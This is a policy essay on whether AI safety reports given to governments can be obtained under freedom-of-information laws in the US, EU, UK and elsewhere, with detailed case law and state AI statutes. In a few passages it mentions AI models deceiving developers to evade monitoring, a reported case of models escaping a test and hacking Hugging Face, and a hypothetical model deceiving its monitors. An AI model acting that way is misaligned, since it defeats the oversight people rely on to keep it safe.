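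*The Washington Post* did somewhat better when it sued NHTSA in 2024 for fuller data on crashes in which a Tesla was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance systems. The regulator requires carmakers to report these crashes and publishes much of the data, but lets companies claim confidentiality for a few fields. Three were in dispute: the hardware and software versions, the written narrative of each crash, and data on the "operational design domain", the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which a system is meant to work.

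Tesla joined the case on the agency's side. It argued that rivals could use the data to assess its hardware and software, and so learn cheaply what Tesla had spent a great deal to learn, according to *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025). It also claimed "disparagement harm", because competitors might draw mistaken conclusions from preliminary reports and use them to promote their own products. This argument seems designed to fit the D.C. Circuit's old footnote, because it presents bad publicity as harm done by a competitor.

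The judge ruled partly for each side, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that the version data and crash narratives were confidential and that releasing them would cause competitive harm, but could not conclude that NHTSA had shown harm for the data on operating conditions. Agencies can sometimes fix such a failure of proof with a more detailed declaration. Still, the ruling shows that a confidentiality claim can fail the harm requirement for individual data fields, even when a company and its regulator agree that everything should stay secret.

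Companies often prepare for this dispute when they submit a record. In a letter to NHTSA about an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla asked the agency to keep its submission confidential because it revealed planned changes, the data points Tesla captures, and its assessment of the system's performance. Protecting the planned changes is easy to justify. The assessment corresponds to part A, and including both in one document makes it harder to release the assessment without the planned changes.

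### Parts A to D under Exemption 4

Part D is the easiest to withhold because courts have long treated customer lists as commercial information, developers keep them private, and a rival could use one immediately. The release date has the same protection until the developer announces it.

Part B would probably stay secret as well. The developer can argue that a rival would save months by copying its tests, which is the harm Mehta accepted in the beef case. The developer's claim is weaker for prompts it took from published papers. Mehta held that Tyson could protect a method it had adapted from public sources, but a prompt that appears word for word in a published benchmark is already public, and the agency should release it.

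Exemption 4 probably covers part C but fits it poorly. The main reason for secrecy is that an attacker could use the weakness, while the exemption requires harm to the developer's business. The agency would have to argue that the developer would lose money and customers if the model were attacked, or that a rival could learn from the design of its safeguards. Both arguments are plausible, but the first largely disappears once the developer fixes the weakness.

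An agency would have the most trouble with part A. The finding is commercial, and a court would probably call it confidential before launch. The agency would then have to say what harm would follow from releasing the single finding that the model crossed a stated threshold. Before launch, rivals might learn that the developer has reached a certain level of capability, which could be valuable to them. After launch, anyone can test the model, and the remaining harm is mostly to the developer's reputation. The *Post* ruling helps the requester because it shows that a judge will separate the less revealing data in a safety report from the narrative around it. But crash narratives are safety findings too, and Tesla was able to keep those confidential. A requester should ask for the finding alone and expect the agency to withhold the pages that explain it.

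### The European Union's commercial exception

EU institutions follow Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents they receive as well as those they write. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine the commercial interests of a person or company, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Under a separate exception with the same override, it must refuse access if disclosure would undermine the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits.

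The commercial exception requires evidence of harm when an institution applies it to a single document. In *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a partly redacted clinical study report on the company's treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to show how releasing the remaining text would undermine its commercial interests, and that the risk had to be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. Claiming that the whole report was commercially valuable was not enough.

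A clinical study report is a fair model for the example report, since both record how a company tested a product for danger before selling it. Under this approach, the developer could protect the customer list in part D and the original test methods in part B by explaining how a rival would use them. It would need a more specific argument to protect part A. The institution must release any part of a document that no exception covers.

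### The general presumption of confidentiality

The institution can skip this examination for some kinds of file. Under the general presumption of confidentiality, it may refuse a whole class of documents because disclosing any of them would normally cause the same harm. The Court of Justice accepted this presumption in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), which concerned a file on state aid to a German glass company. State aid rules did not let interested companies see the Commission's file, and the Court reasoned that those rules would lose their effect if the companies could get it through a public access request.

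The Court later extended the presumption to merger files and, in *Commission v EnBW* (2014), to cartel files. EnBW, a German energy company, wanted the file on a cartel of electrical equipment makers so that it could claim damages. The Court allowed the Commission to refuse, even though the investigation had ended. When the presumption applies, the institution does not have to read each document or release parts of it. The requester can still try to show that a particular document falls outside the presumption or that a public interest overrides it, but this is very hard without seeing the document or a list of the file's contents.

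In December 2024 the Commission wrote general presumptions into its rules of procedure, giving officials a written starting point for requests for investigation files. The rules cannot add exceptions to the regulation, because the Commission cannot on its own amend a law made by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. In a lawsuit, the EU courts would ask whether the regulation justifies a presumption for that kind of file.

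Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The file from such an investigation would contain the developer's answers, the Commission's test results and correspondence about both. The Commission would have a good case for treating it like a cartel file, because the Act has its own confidentiality clause and gives the company under investigation procedural rights that it does not give the public. Companies might also answer less fully if rivals could read their replies.

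There are also reasons to keep the presumption narrow. The Act aims partly to protect health and safety, and the public has a stronger claim to know about a dangerous product than EnBW had to evidence for its damages claim. The presumption also fits some documents in the file better than others. Suppose the developer had sent the example report to the Commission as a routine filing a year before any investigation. It would then have been an ordinary document, and the Commission would have had to consider parts A to D separately, as the medicines agency did with the clinical report. If officials later added it to an investigation file, the Commission could argue that the presumption now covered all 40 pages. A requester who knows that a report exists should therefore ask for it before an investigation begins. If one has already begun, the request should name the report and explain why it existed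 independently of the case.

### The United Kingdom's two exemptions

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has separate exemptions for information given in confidence (section 41) and commercial interests (section 43). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute, handles requests about the Institute and can use either exemption.

Section 41 applies if the authority obtained the information from someone else and disclosing it would be a breach of confidence that the person could sue over. Courts usually look for three things: the information is private and not trivial, the recipient knew it had to keep the information confidential, and disclosure would harm the person who supplied it. The exemption is absolute, so the authority does not apply the Act's separate public interest test. The public interest still matters because it is a defence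 to a claim for breach of confidence, but the requester has to make the argument through that defence.

A report that a developer handed over under a voluntary agreement would meet most of these conditions, including for part A. The main limit is the requirement that the information be "obtained" from someone else. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), the Information Tribunal held that the council, which ran the local airport, had not obtained the terms of its agreement with Ryanair from the airline, because the two sides had negotiated them together. By the same reasoning, section 41 would not usually cover the terms of the Institute's agreements with developers. It would also be hard to apply to the results of tests that the Institute designed and ran, except where they repeat what a developer told it.

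For those records the department would have to use section 43. It covers trade secrets and information whose disclosure would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests. "Likely" here means a real and significant risk, which can be less than an even chance. The exemption is subject to the public-interest test. The *Derry* tribunal also refused to accept the council's guesses about how disclosure would affect Ryanair, because Ryanair had not given evidence of its own concerns. To withhold the Institute's version of part A, the department would need the developer to explain what sales or advantage the developer expected to lose.

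So in Britain, which test applies can depend on who wrote the finding. If the developer wrote part A, section 41 probably covers it, and the requester has to rely on a defence to breach of confidence. If the Institute reached the same conclusion from its own tests, the requester can argue that the harm is speculative and then ask for the full balancing of interests. Part D would be exempt under either section until the developer announced its customers and release date. The test for part B depends on who wrote the prompts.

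### How security exemptions differ

Commercial exemptions protect a company and depend mostly on its evidence. Because security exemptions protect the public or the state, the government can claim them even if the developer is willing to have the record released. Part C is the most likely to fall under a security exemption, followed by any prompts in part B that would help an attacker.

FOIA has no general exemption for information that is dangerous but unclassified. *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) arose when a man living near a weapons depot in Washington State requested maps showing how far an explosion there could reach. The Navy withheld them under an exemption for internal personnel rules, which lower courts had extended to security information. The Supreme Court held that the maps did not concern personnel, and suggested that the government classify such material or use another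 exemption.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. Officials may classify information only if the government produced or controls it and they can identify the damage its release would do to national security. A description of how to make a model give useful help with a biological weapon could qualify, but a description of the same weakness in a model that writes advertising copy could not. Courts give substantial weight to officials' accounts of such harm, which makes classification a much stronger barrier to disclosure than Exemption 4 and also leaves it open to overuse. A careful agency would classify the description in part C and leave the conclusion in part A unclassified.

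Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques when publishing them could help people evade the law. When the tax publisher Tax Analysts requested the "data cards" of AI models that the Internal Revenue Service uses, the IRS argued that the exemption covered much of their contents. In October 2026 a federal judge accepted only part of the agency's case, according to the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*. CAISI would have more difficulty using this exemption because it tests models under voluntary agreements and does not enforce any law.

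European rules are stricter in one respect. An EU institution must refuse a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, and no public interest can override that refusal. In Britain, section 24 protects information when secrecy is needed to safeguard national security, but it is subject to the public-interest test. Section 23 is not subject to that test. It covers anything that came from listed security bodies or relates to them, with no need to show that disclosure would do harm. One of those bodies is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. If the Centre had helped the AI Security Institute to study the weakness in part C, the passages about its work would be exempt under section 23.

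## AI laws that take safety reports out of public-records law

An official who withholds a record under a commercial or security exemption normally has to read it and explain why it qualifies. A legislature can remove most of this work with a statutory secrecy provision, a clause in another law that takes a class of records out of FOI law. California, New York and Illinois have put such clauses in their laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, so the public cannot request many of the new records that governments receive.

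### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025. In a signing statement, the Governor of California (2025) listed the documents that companies must publish as a gain for transparency and the new channel for reporting incidents as a gain for safety. Public access to the published documents is very different from public access to the incident reports.

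California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them, decides whether to release a model and responds to incidents. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it launches a new model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security.

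"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, giving the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

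The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had escaped an internal test onto the internet and hacked into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. If a similar escape injured nobody and did less than catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if it involved that kind of deception.

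Section 22757.13(f), which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts three kinds of record from the California Public Records Act, the state's FOI law: reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees under the Act's whistleblower rules. The exemption has no time limit or public-interest override, and it covers each record in full, so a requester has no right to even the harmless parts.

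The Act still allows, but does not require, the Office or the state's Attorney General to share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. For internal-use summaries, the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

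The public will get a yearly summary instead. From January 1, 2027, the Office must report to the Legislature and the Governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, and the report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so a precise account of one incident would often identify the developer, and the Office may have to be vague.

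Under SB 53, how much the public learned about the finding in part A of the example report would depend on whether the developer released the model. If a large developer released it, the transparency report would have to summarize the result. If the developer used the model only inside the company, even if it did so because it considered the model too dangerous to release, the result would go to the Office in a summary that nobody outside government could request.

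Some related records fall outside the exemption, which does not mention the Office's own memos about a report or full evaluations that developers provide voluntarily. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. That authority could be a police force, whose copy was never "submitted to the Office". The ordinary Public Records Act applies to these records. It has its own exemptions, including one for police investigations, and it lets an agency withhold a record if the agency shows that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Under subdivision (f), the Office does not have to meet that test for the reports most likely to interest the public.

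### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the legislature's bill or replace its text with California's, and the two sides settled on a version that borrowed much of the California law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, take effect on January 1, 2027, and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

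New York, like California, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report incidents to the state. Both incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from Article 6 of the Public Officers Law, which is New York's FOI law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes two differences from California's law. New York's office "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when it passes a report on, while California's must consider them. The New York office's yearly report, which starts in 2028, will also include anonymised incident data and any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of the developers' models. The second difference could matter more to the public, because it would give the office clear authority to describe a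 serious finding if it wanted to.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency. The law exempts certain information from the Illinois FOI law, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

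### Exemption 3 of the federal FOIA

State secrecy clauses do not bind federal agencies. If California forwards an incident report to CAISI, the federal copy becomes an agency record subject to FOIA. Exemption 3 covers only records that another federal statute specifically exempts from disclosure, so California's secrecy clause would not qualify. To withhold the report, CAISI would need to rely on Exemption 4 or a security exemption, although California could refuse a request for the same report without reading it.

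Where Congress has passed a secrecy statute, an agency can use Exemption 3 much more easily than the exemption for commercial information. The statute must leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for it, or refer to particular types of material. A court asks only whether such a statute exists and whether the record falls within it. The agency doesn't have to show foreseeable harm.

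Congress wrote most of this test in response to *FAA v. Robertson* (1975), in which a group associated with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sought the Federal Aviation Administration's safety reports on how well airlines operated and maintained their aircraft. The airlines' trade association objected that the inspection program depended on confidentiality. The law at the time let the head of the agency withhold information if its release would hurt the objecting party and the public interest did not require disclosure. The Supreme Court held that a statute granting such broad discretion qualified under Exemption 3, and Congress narrowed the exemption the following year. Unlike SB 53's exemption, the old statute mentioned the public interest.

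A secrecy statute enacted since 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. Two federal appeals courts applied this rule in 2020 to a spending law that barred the government's firearms bureau from releasing data on guns traced to crimes. The 2012 version of the ban did not cite the exemption, so both courts held that it could not justify refusing a FOIA request. An AI law that merely calls reports "confidential" would probably have the same problem.

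An older statute might already cover some of CAISI's work. It governs cooperative research and development agreements between federal laboratories and companies, and it prohibits release of the trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company supplies under one. It also lets the laboratory withhold its own results from FOIA requesters for up to five years if those results would have counted as confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. If a CAISI agreement took this form, a requester seeking the government's own test results could not rely on the best argument for their release, which is that Exemption 4 doesn't cover what an agency creates. A requester should therefore ask for the agreement along with the results.

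### Cyber-threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the federal secrecy statute most relevant to the weakness in part C. It protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or each other. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the Act's protections, which include immunity from some lawsuits and exemption from federal, state, tribal and local FOI laws. The Act cites Exemption 3 and gives agencies no discretion to release the information.

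An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, including security vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them. Part C fits this definition well if an attacker could use the weakness to steal other users' data or take over the system that runs the model. It fits less well if the weakness lets someone persuade the model to explain how to make a toxin, because the Act is about attacks on information systems. The Act would not cover the finding in part A, which does not describe a vulnerability, even if the developer sent the whole report through the government's cyber-sharing channel. It would normally not cover the test methods in part B or the customer list in part D either.

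This protection has lapsed twice. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before a spending law extended it to September 30, 2026, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) records. That law covered the gaps retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap budget then extended the protection to December 11, 2026.

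The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). If the Act lapses again, information that companies have already shared stays protected. A developer that reports a new vulnerability during the lapse would have to rely on the other exemptions unless Congress again backdated the renewal.

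### The federal AI bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety reporting. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department. Section 5(r) would exempt those reports, their summaries and the supporting material from FOIA.

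Within 30 days of receiving an assessment, the developer would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and describe what it had removed and why. Federal officials and state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to review it. Members of the public could not request that review. The department that regulates the company would decide whether a passage should be secret, whereas a judge can decide this in a FOIA lawsuit.

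The bill would close assessment reports completely to requesters, but it handles incident reports differently. Developers would submit them "confidentially", and Commerce would have to limit access to staff who need to know, but section 4, which sets up the reporting channel, has no FOIA exemption. Under the 2009 rule, the word "confidentially" would probably not be enough for Exemption 3. A requester could then ask for incident reports and make Commerce justify each refusal under Exemption 4 or a security exemption. The omission looks more like an oversight than a choice, and Congress could easily fix it.

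Section 5(r) has a smaller flaw of the same kind, because it cites FOIA's section of the US Code but not Exemption 3. A requester could argue that this fails the 2009 rule, but the agency would probably win by answering that Congress made it very clear that it wanted the reports exempt.

These choices would also affect states, because the wider package would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's co-author, cited by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress adopted the package with the gap in section 4, incident reports would move from state systems that exempt them from public-records law to a federal one that might not. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. A bill that doesn't pass before the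 new Congress meets in January has to start again, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Their AI plans are still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Other proposals are less specific about public access. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce, which would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours. In his announcement, carried in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Moran promises protections for "sensitive, classified, and security-relevant information" but does not mention FOIA. A draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating would require developers to be transparent about test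 findings and would require outside evaluators to report imminent dangers to Commerce within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The reported terms do not cover whether the public could request those reports.

### The EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. The Act does not exempt any class of records from the EU's access regulation, Regulation 1049/2001. Under Article 78, the interests to be protected are intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code; the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information. The same duty covers what developers of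 general-purpose models give the Commission, such as test results and reports of serious incidents.

Article 78 also requires authorities to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. If someone waits two years to request a file, the Commission may already have properly deleted it. The article still leaves authorities free to issue warnings, so it would not stop the Commission from telling the public that a model was dangerous.

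The protection for trade secrets has an exception for "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. Under Article 5, a court must reject a company's claim against someone who revealed a trade secret to exercise freedom of expression and information, including press freedom, or who revealed wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The court must also reject the claim if workers told their representatives what those representatives needed to know, or if the disclosure protected another legitimate interest that the law recognises.

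It is unclear how a defence for journalists and whistleblowers applies to an official deciding on an access request. A requester could argue that the law recognises access to EU documents as a right, so trade secrecy under Article 78 must give way when that right requires it. The argument is reasonable but probably adds little, because the access regulation already has a public-interest override. The exception also applies only to business secrets, so it doesn't affect Article 78's protection for investigations or security, which the Commission would be more likely to cite for part C.

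Authorities must apply Article 78 in accordance with national law and EU law, which includes the access regulation. Neither law has a clause giving it priority over the other. In *EnBW*, the Court of Justice held that institutions must apply competition rules and the access regulation in a way that makes them compatible, and it would probably take the same approach here. For a document outside an investigation file, the Commission could cite Article 78 as evidence that companies expect confidentiality, but it would still have to apply the regulation's exceptions and public-interest override. Requests to national authorities would fall under national FOI law instead.

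The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, also provides for some voluntary publication. Developers sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm). The model report would contain much of what is in the example report.

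Signatories to the Code must publish summarised versions of their framework and model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries give high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, and signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 has no necessity condition, so a large developer in California must summarise its results even if it thinks publication is unnecessary. The Code does not commit signatories to publishing reports of serious incidents, and Meta declined to sign it.

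### Whether secrecy makes companies more candid

The main argument for exempting these reports from public-records law is that companies will report more, and in more detail, if rivals, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot get the reports. This applies even when reporting is compulsory, because companies still have discretion. SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of an incident, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether an event meets the definition. A company lawyer who expected the report to become public would have reason to advise brevity, or to conclude that a borderline event did not qualify. Congress accepted this reasoning for compulsory reports in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which exempts the reports from FOIA. Companies will have 72 hours to report an attack once the final rule takes effect, probably in early 2027,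 according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

The evidence from cybersecurity is thin. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, argues that organisations have shared more over the past decade, often relying on the 2015 Act's protections. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups told House leaders in July 2026 that a new Treasury clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities depends on the same protections. But when the Act lapsed in October 2025, the effect on data-sharing appears to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), which gave no figures. The lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the Act. The lapse also removed the Act's protection from lawsuits,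 which companies may value more than the FOI exemption, so even a sharp fall in sharing would not have shown which of the two mattered.

Aviation has a longer record with confidential safety reports. NASA has collected them from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The FAA started the program but had NASA handle the reports because it expected people to be more willing to confide in an agency that could not punish them. The system now receives thousands of reports a month, partly, it must be, because the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database, so the program is good evidence for hiding who reported an error but only weak evidence for hiding what happened.

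A separate 1996 law lets the FAA withhold safety information that companies provide voluntarily if disclosure would discourage them from providing it. In 2025 the agency proposed to use this power for information that companies submit to two safety programs, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Wants Some Aviation Safety Information Kept Under Wraps* (2025). An earlier proposal of the same kind came close to testing whether disclosure discourages reporting. After birds disabled both engines of an airliner that then landed on the Hudson River in January 2009, reporters asked for the FAA's database of bird strikes. The agency proposed to close the database, warning that airports and airlines would otherwise stop reporting. After public objections, the government released it that April. Contrary to the agency's warning, reported strikes rose from fewer than 8,000 in 2008 to more than 13,000 in 2014.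 The Hudson landing probably encouraged reporting, so the figures can't show that openness helped.

The candour argument is probably stronger for AI than the aviation figures suggest, especially for near misses that the developer could plausibly decide not to report. Airlines are rarely to blame for bird strikes, whereas a report that a model deceived its developer could badly damage the developer's reputation and help people suing it.

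Critics can agree that some safety reports need secrecy and still object to a blanket exemption, because it also covers reports that don't. SB 53 exempts reports about unfixed weaknesses from disclosure, but it also exempts a report about a weakness the developer fixed three years ago, or one whose contents the company has already announced. No official has to check whether the reason for secrecy still applies. Even the FAA's rules for voluntarily submitted safety information allow disclosure when a dangerous condition remains uncorrected. Carmakers still file the crash reports that NHTSA requires, although the agency publishes much of the data.

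Supporters of the exemption would answer that, under a case-by-case test, companies writing a report can't predict how an official will weigh the public interest years later. That is a fair objection to a general balancing test, but it is less persuasive against a narrow rule that companies could read in advance, such as one that opened a report once the danger had passed.

The lack of such a rule would matter most after a disaster. Suppose a developer tells the Office of Emergency Services that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and six months later the same model helps carry out a lethal attack. Someone trying to find out what the state had been told could request the Office's own emails and memos, subject to the usual exemptions. The report itself would stay exempt from disclosure under the Public Records Act regardless of the death toll, and a judge would have no public-interest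 test to apply.

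## How a public-interest override is decided

When an exemption applies and no secrecy statute covers the record, the outcome may depend on how the legislature worded the public-interest override. The wording determines whether the record is released when the interests for and against disclosure are equally balanced, and often which side has to justify its position.

### Four kinds of test

| Law | Test for confidential business information | If the interests are equal | Main limit |
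|---|---|---|---|
| US FOIA, Exemption 4 | No override | No weighing takes place | Public importance is irrelevant once the exemption applies |
| UK Act, section 43 | The interest in secrecy must outweigh the interest in disclosure | Release | Information that an outsider gave in confidence usually falls under section 41 |
| EU Regulation 1049/2001, Article 4(2) | "Overriding public interest in disclosure" | Refuse | The requester has to establish the override |
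| Canada's Access to Information Act, section 20(6) | The interest in disclosure must clearly outweigh the company's losses | Refuse | Only health, safety and the environment count |

Under the UK test, decision-makers weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in withholding the information. A developer's lost sales matter less in themselves than the public's reasons for protecting developers, such as keeping them willing to give the AI Security Institute access to their models.

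The Canadian test has two further limits. It excludes trade secrets, and release is optional even when the conditions hold, because the head of a government institution "may" release the information. South Africa's section 70, by contrast, makes release compulsory. In the Canadian test, the losses on the company's side include financial loss, a weaker competitive or negotiating position, and damage to the security of its networks.

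In Australia, an agency must release information about a company's business affairs unless doing so would, on balance, be contrary to the public interest. Trade secrets and commercially valuable information fall under a separate exemption that has no public-interest test. In India, authorities may release even commercial secrets when a larger public interest warrants it, and a second override extends to security information.

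Security exemptions elsewhere often have no public-interest override. Examples are the EU's exceptions for security and international relations, FOIA's exemption for classified records and section 23 of the UK Act. Canada's exemption for defence and international affairs also has no override, but officials may choose not to apply it.

Records that a public-interest override can't release may still be disclosed as time passes. A non-profit asked the European Commission for documents on the drafting of the AI Act, and the Commission withheld two of 14 in full and two in part to protect international relations. It later gave wider access because time had passed, according to *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

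### What counts as a public interest

British practice offers the most guidance. Wyatt (2020), in *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, lists five kinds of public interest that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office has drawn from past decisions: interest in transparency in general, in the issue, in the specific information, in a suspicion of wrongdoing, and in a full picture of why an authority acted as it did. A request for part A of the example report, the finding that the model crossed a danger threshold, could cite most of these. If the developer had told customers that the model posed no unusual risk, the requester could also cite a suspicion of wrongdoing.

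Australia's Act lists factors in favour of release, such as informing debate on an important matter. It also lists factors that officials must ignore, including embarrassment to the government and the chance that people will be confused. Without that rule, officials might be tempted to withhold alarming test results for either reason.

In Canada, whether the override is available depends on the subject of the record. A finding that the model in part A could help someone make a biological weapon clearly relates to public safety. If the threshold concerned manipulating voters, section 20(6) probably would not apply, however much the public wanted to know.

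EU law does not list the public interests that justify an override, and the courts have mostly said what does not qualify. The latest example is the EU General Court's ruling in *Batchelor v Commission* (*Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)*, 2026). Edward Batchelor, a lawyer who had represented TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked for the Commission's internal papers on whether to designate ByteDance a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition in digital services. The Commission refused to release any of the 15 documents it found, partly because ByteDance was challenging the designation in court. Batchelor argued that the public needed to understand how officials were applying a new law that affected large parts of the economy.

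The court held that other companies' interest in the Commission's reasoning was private. It accepted that transparency and sound administration are public interests, but found them less pressing than protecting the pending lawsuit. It also repeated an older rule that openness carries less weight when an institution administers the law than when it makes it. That rule disadvantages anyone seeking AI safety records, because testing models and supervising developers are administrative work.

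### Who must prove the override, and how precisely

The EU courts were more generous to requesters at first than they were later. In *Turco* (2008), Maurizio Turco had asked the Council of the EU for its lawyers' opinion on a proposed law about the reception of asylum seekers. The Court of Justice held that an institution must itself check for an overriding public interest, and that letting citizens scrutinise the basis of a law could be one.

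Two years later, in the *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* case on state aid, the Court put the burden on the requester. As the General Court restated the test in *Batchelor*, the requester must identify a public interest that could prevail over the reason for refusal. The requester must then show precisely, rather than through general considerations, how releasing these particular documents would serve that interest to the point that transparency outweighs the harm.

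*Access Info* (2018) shows how hard it can be to establish an overriding public interest. The campaign group Access Info Europe wanted the Commission's legal analysis of the EU's 2016 agreement with Turkey to return migrants. It argued that citizens could not hold the institutions to account without seeing the legal basis, and that the migration crisis was serious enough to justify release. The General Court called these arguments too general. Wyatt points out that the court never addressed the claim that the crisis was itself a matter of special public interest.

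The standard is much easier to meet when the institution wants to release. In *Pari Pharma* (2018), the European Medicines Agency had decided to give the drug company Novartis two assessment reports on a competitor's medicine, and the competitor sued to stop it. The agency justified an override by arguing that the disputed passages contained scientific evidence that the medicine benefited some patients and was entitled to be sold despite Novartis's temporary monopoly. The court called these reasons "admittedly succinct" but accepted them. An EU official who thought the public should see part A could therefore probably defend its release in a few sentences, while a requester fighting a refusal has to make specific arguments about pages that only the official has read.

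In the United Kingdom, the authority must show that the interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. Australia's Act also puts the burden on the agency. In Canada, the word "may" gives officials discretion, which makes a refusal harder to overturn. However, in a 2010 case under Ontario's law, the Supreme Court of Canada held that officials with this kind of discretion must genuinely consider the public interest before refusing.

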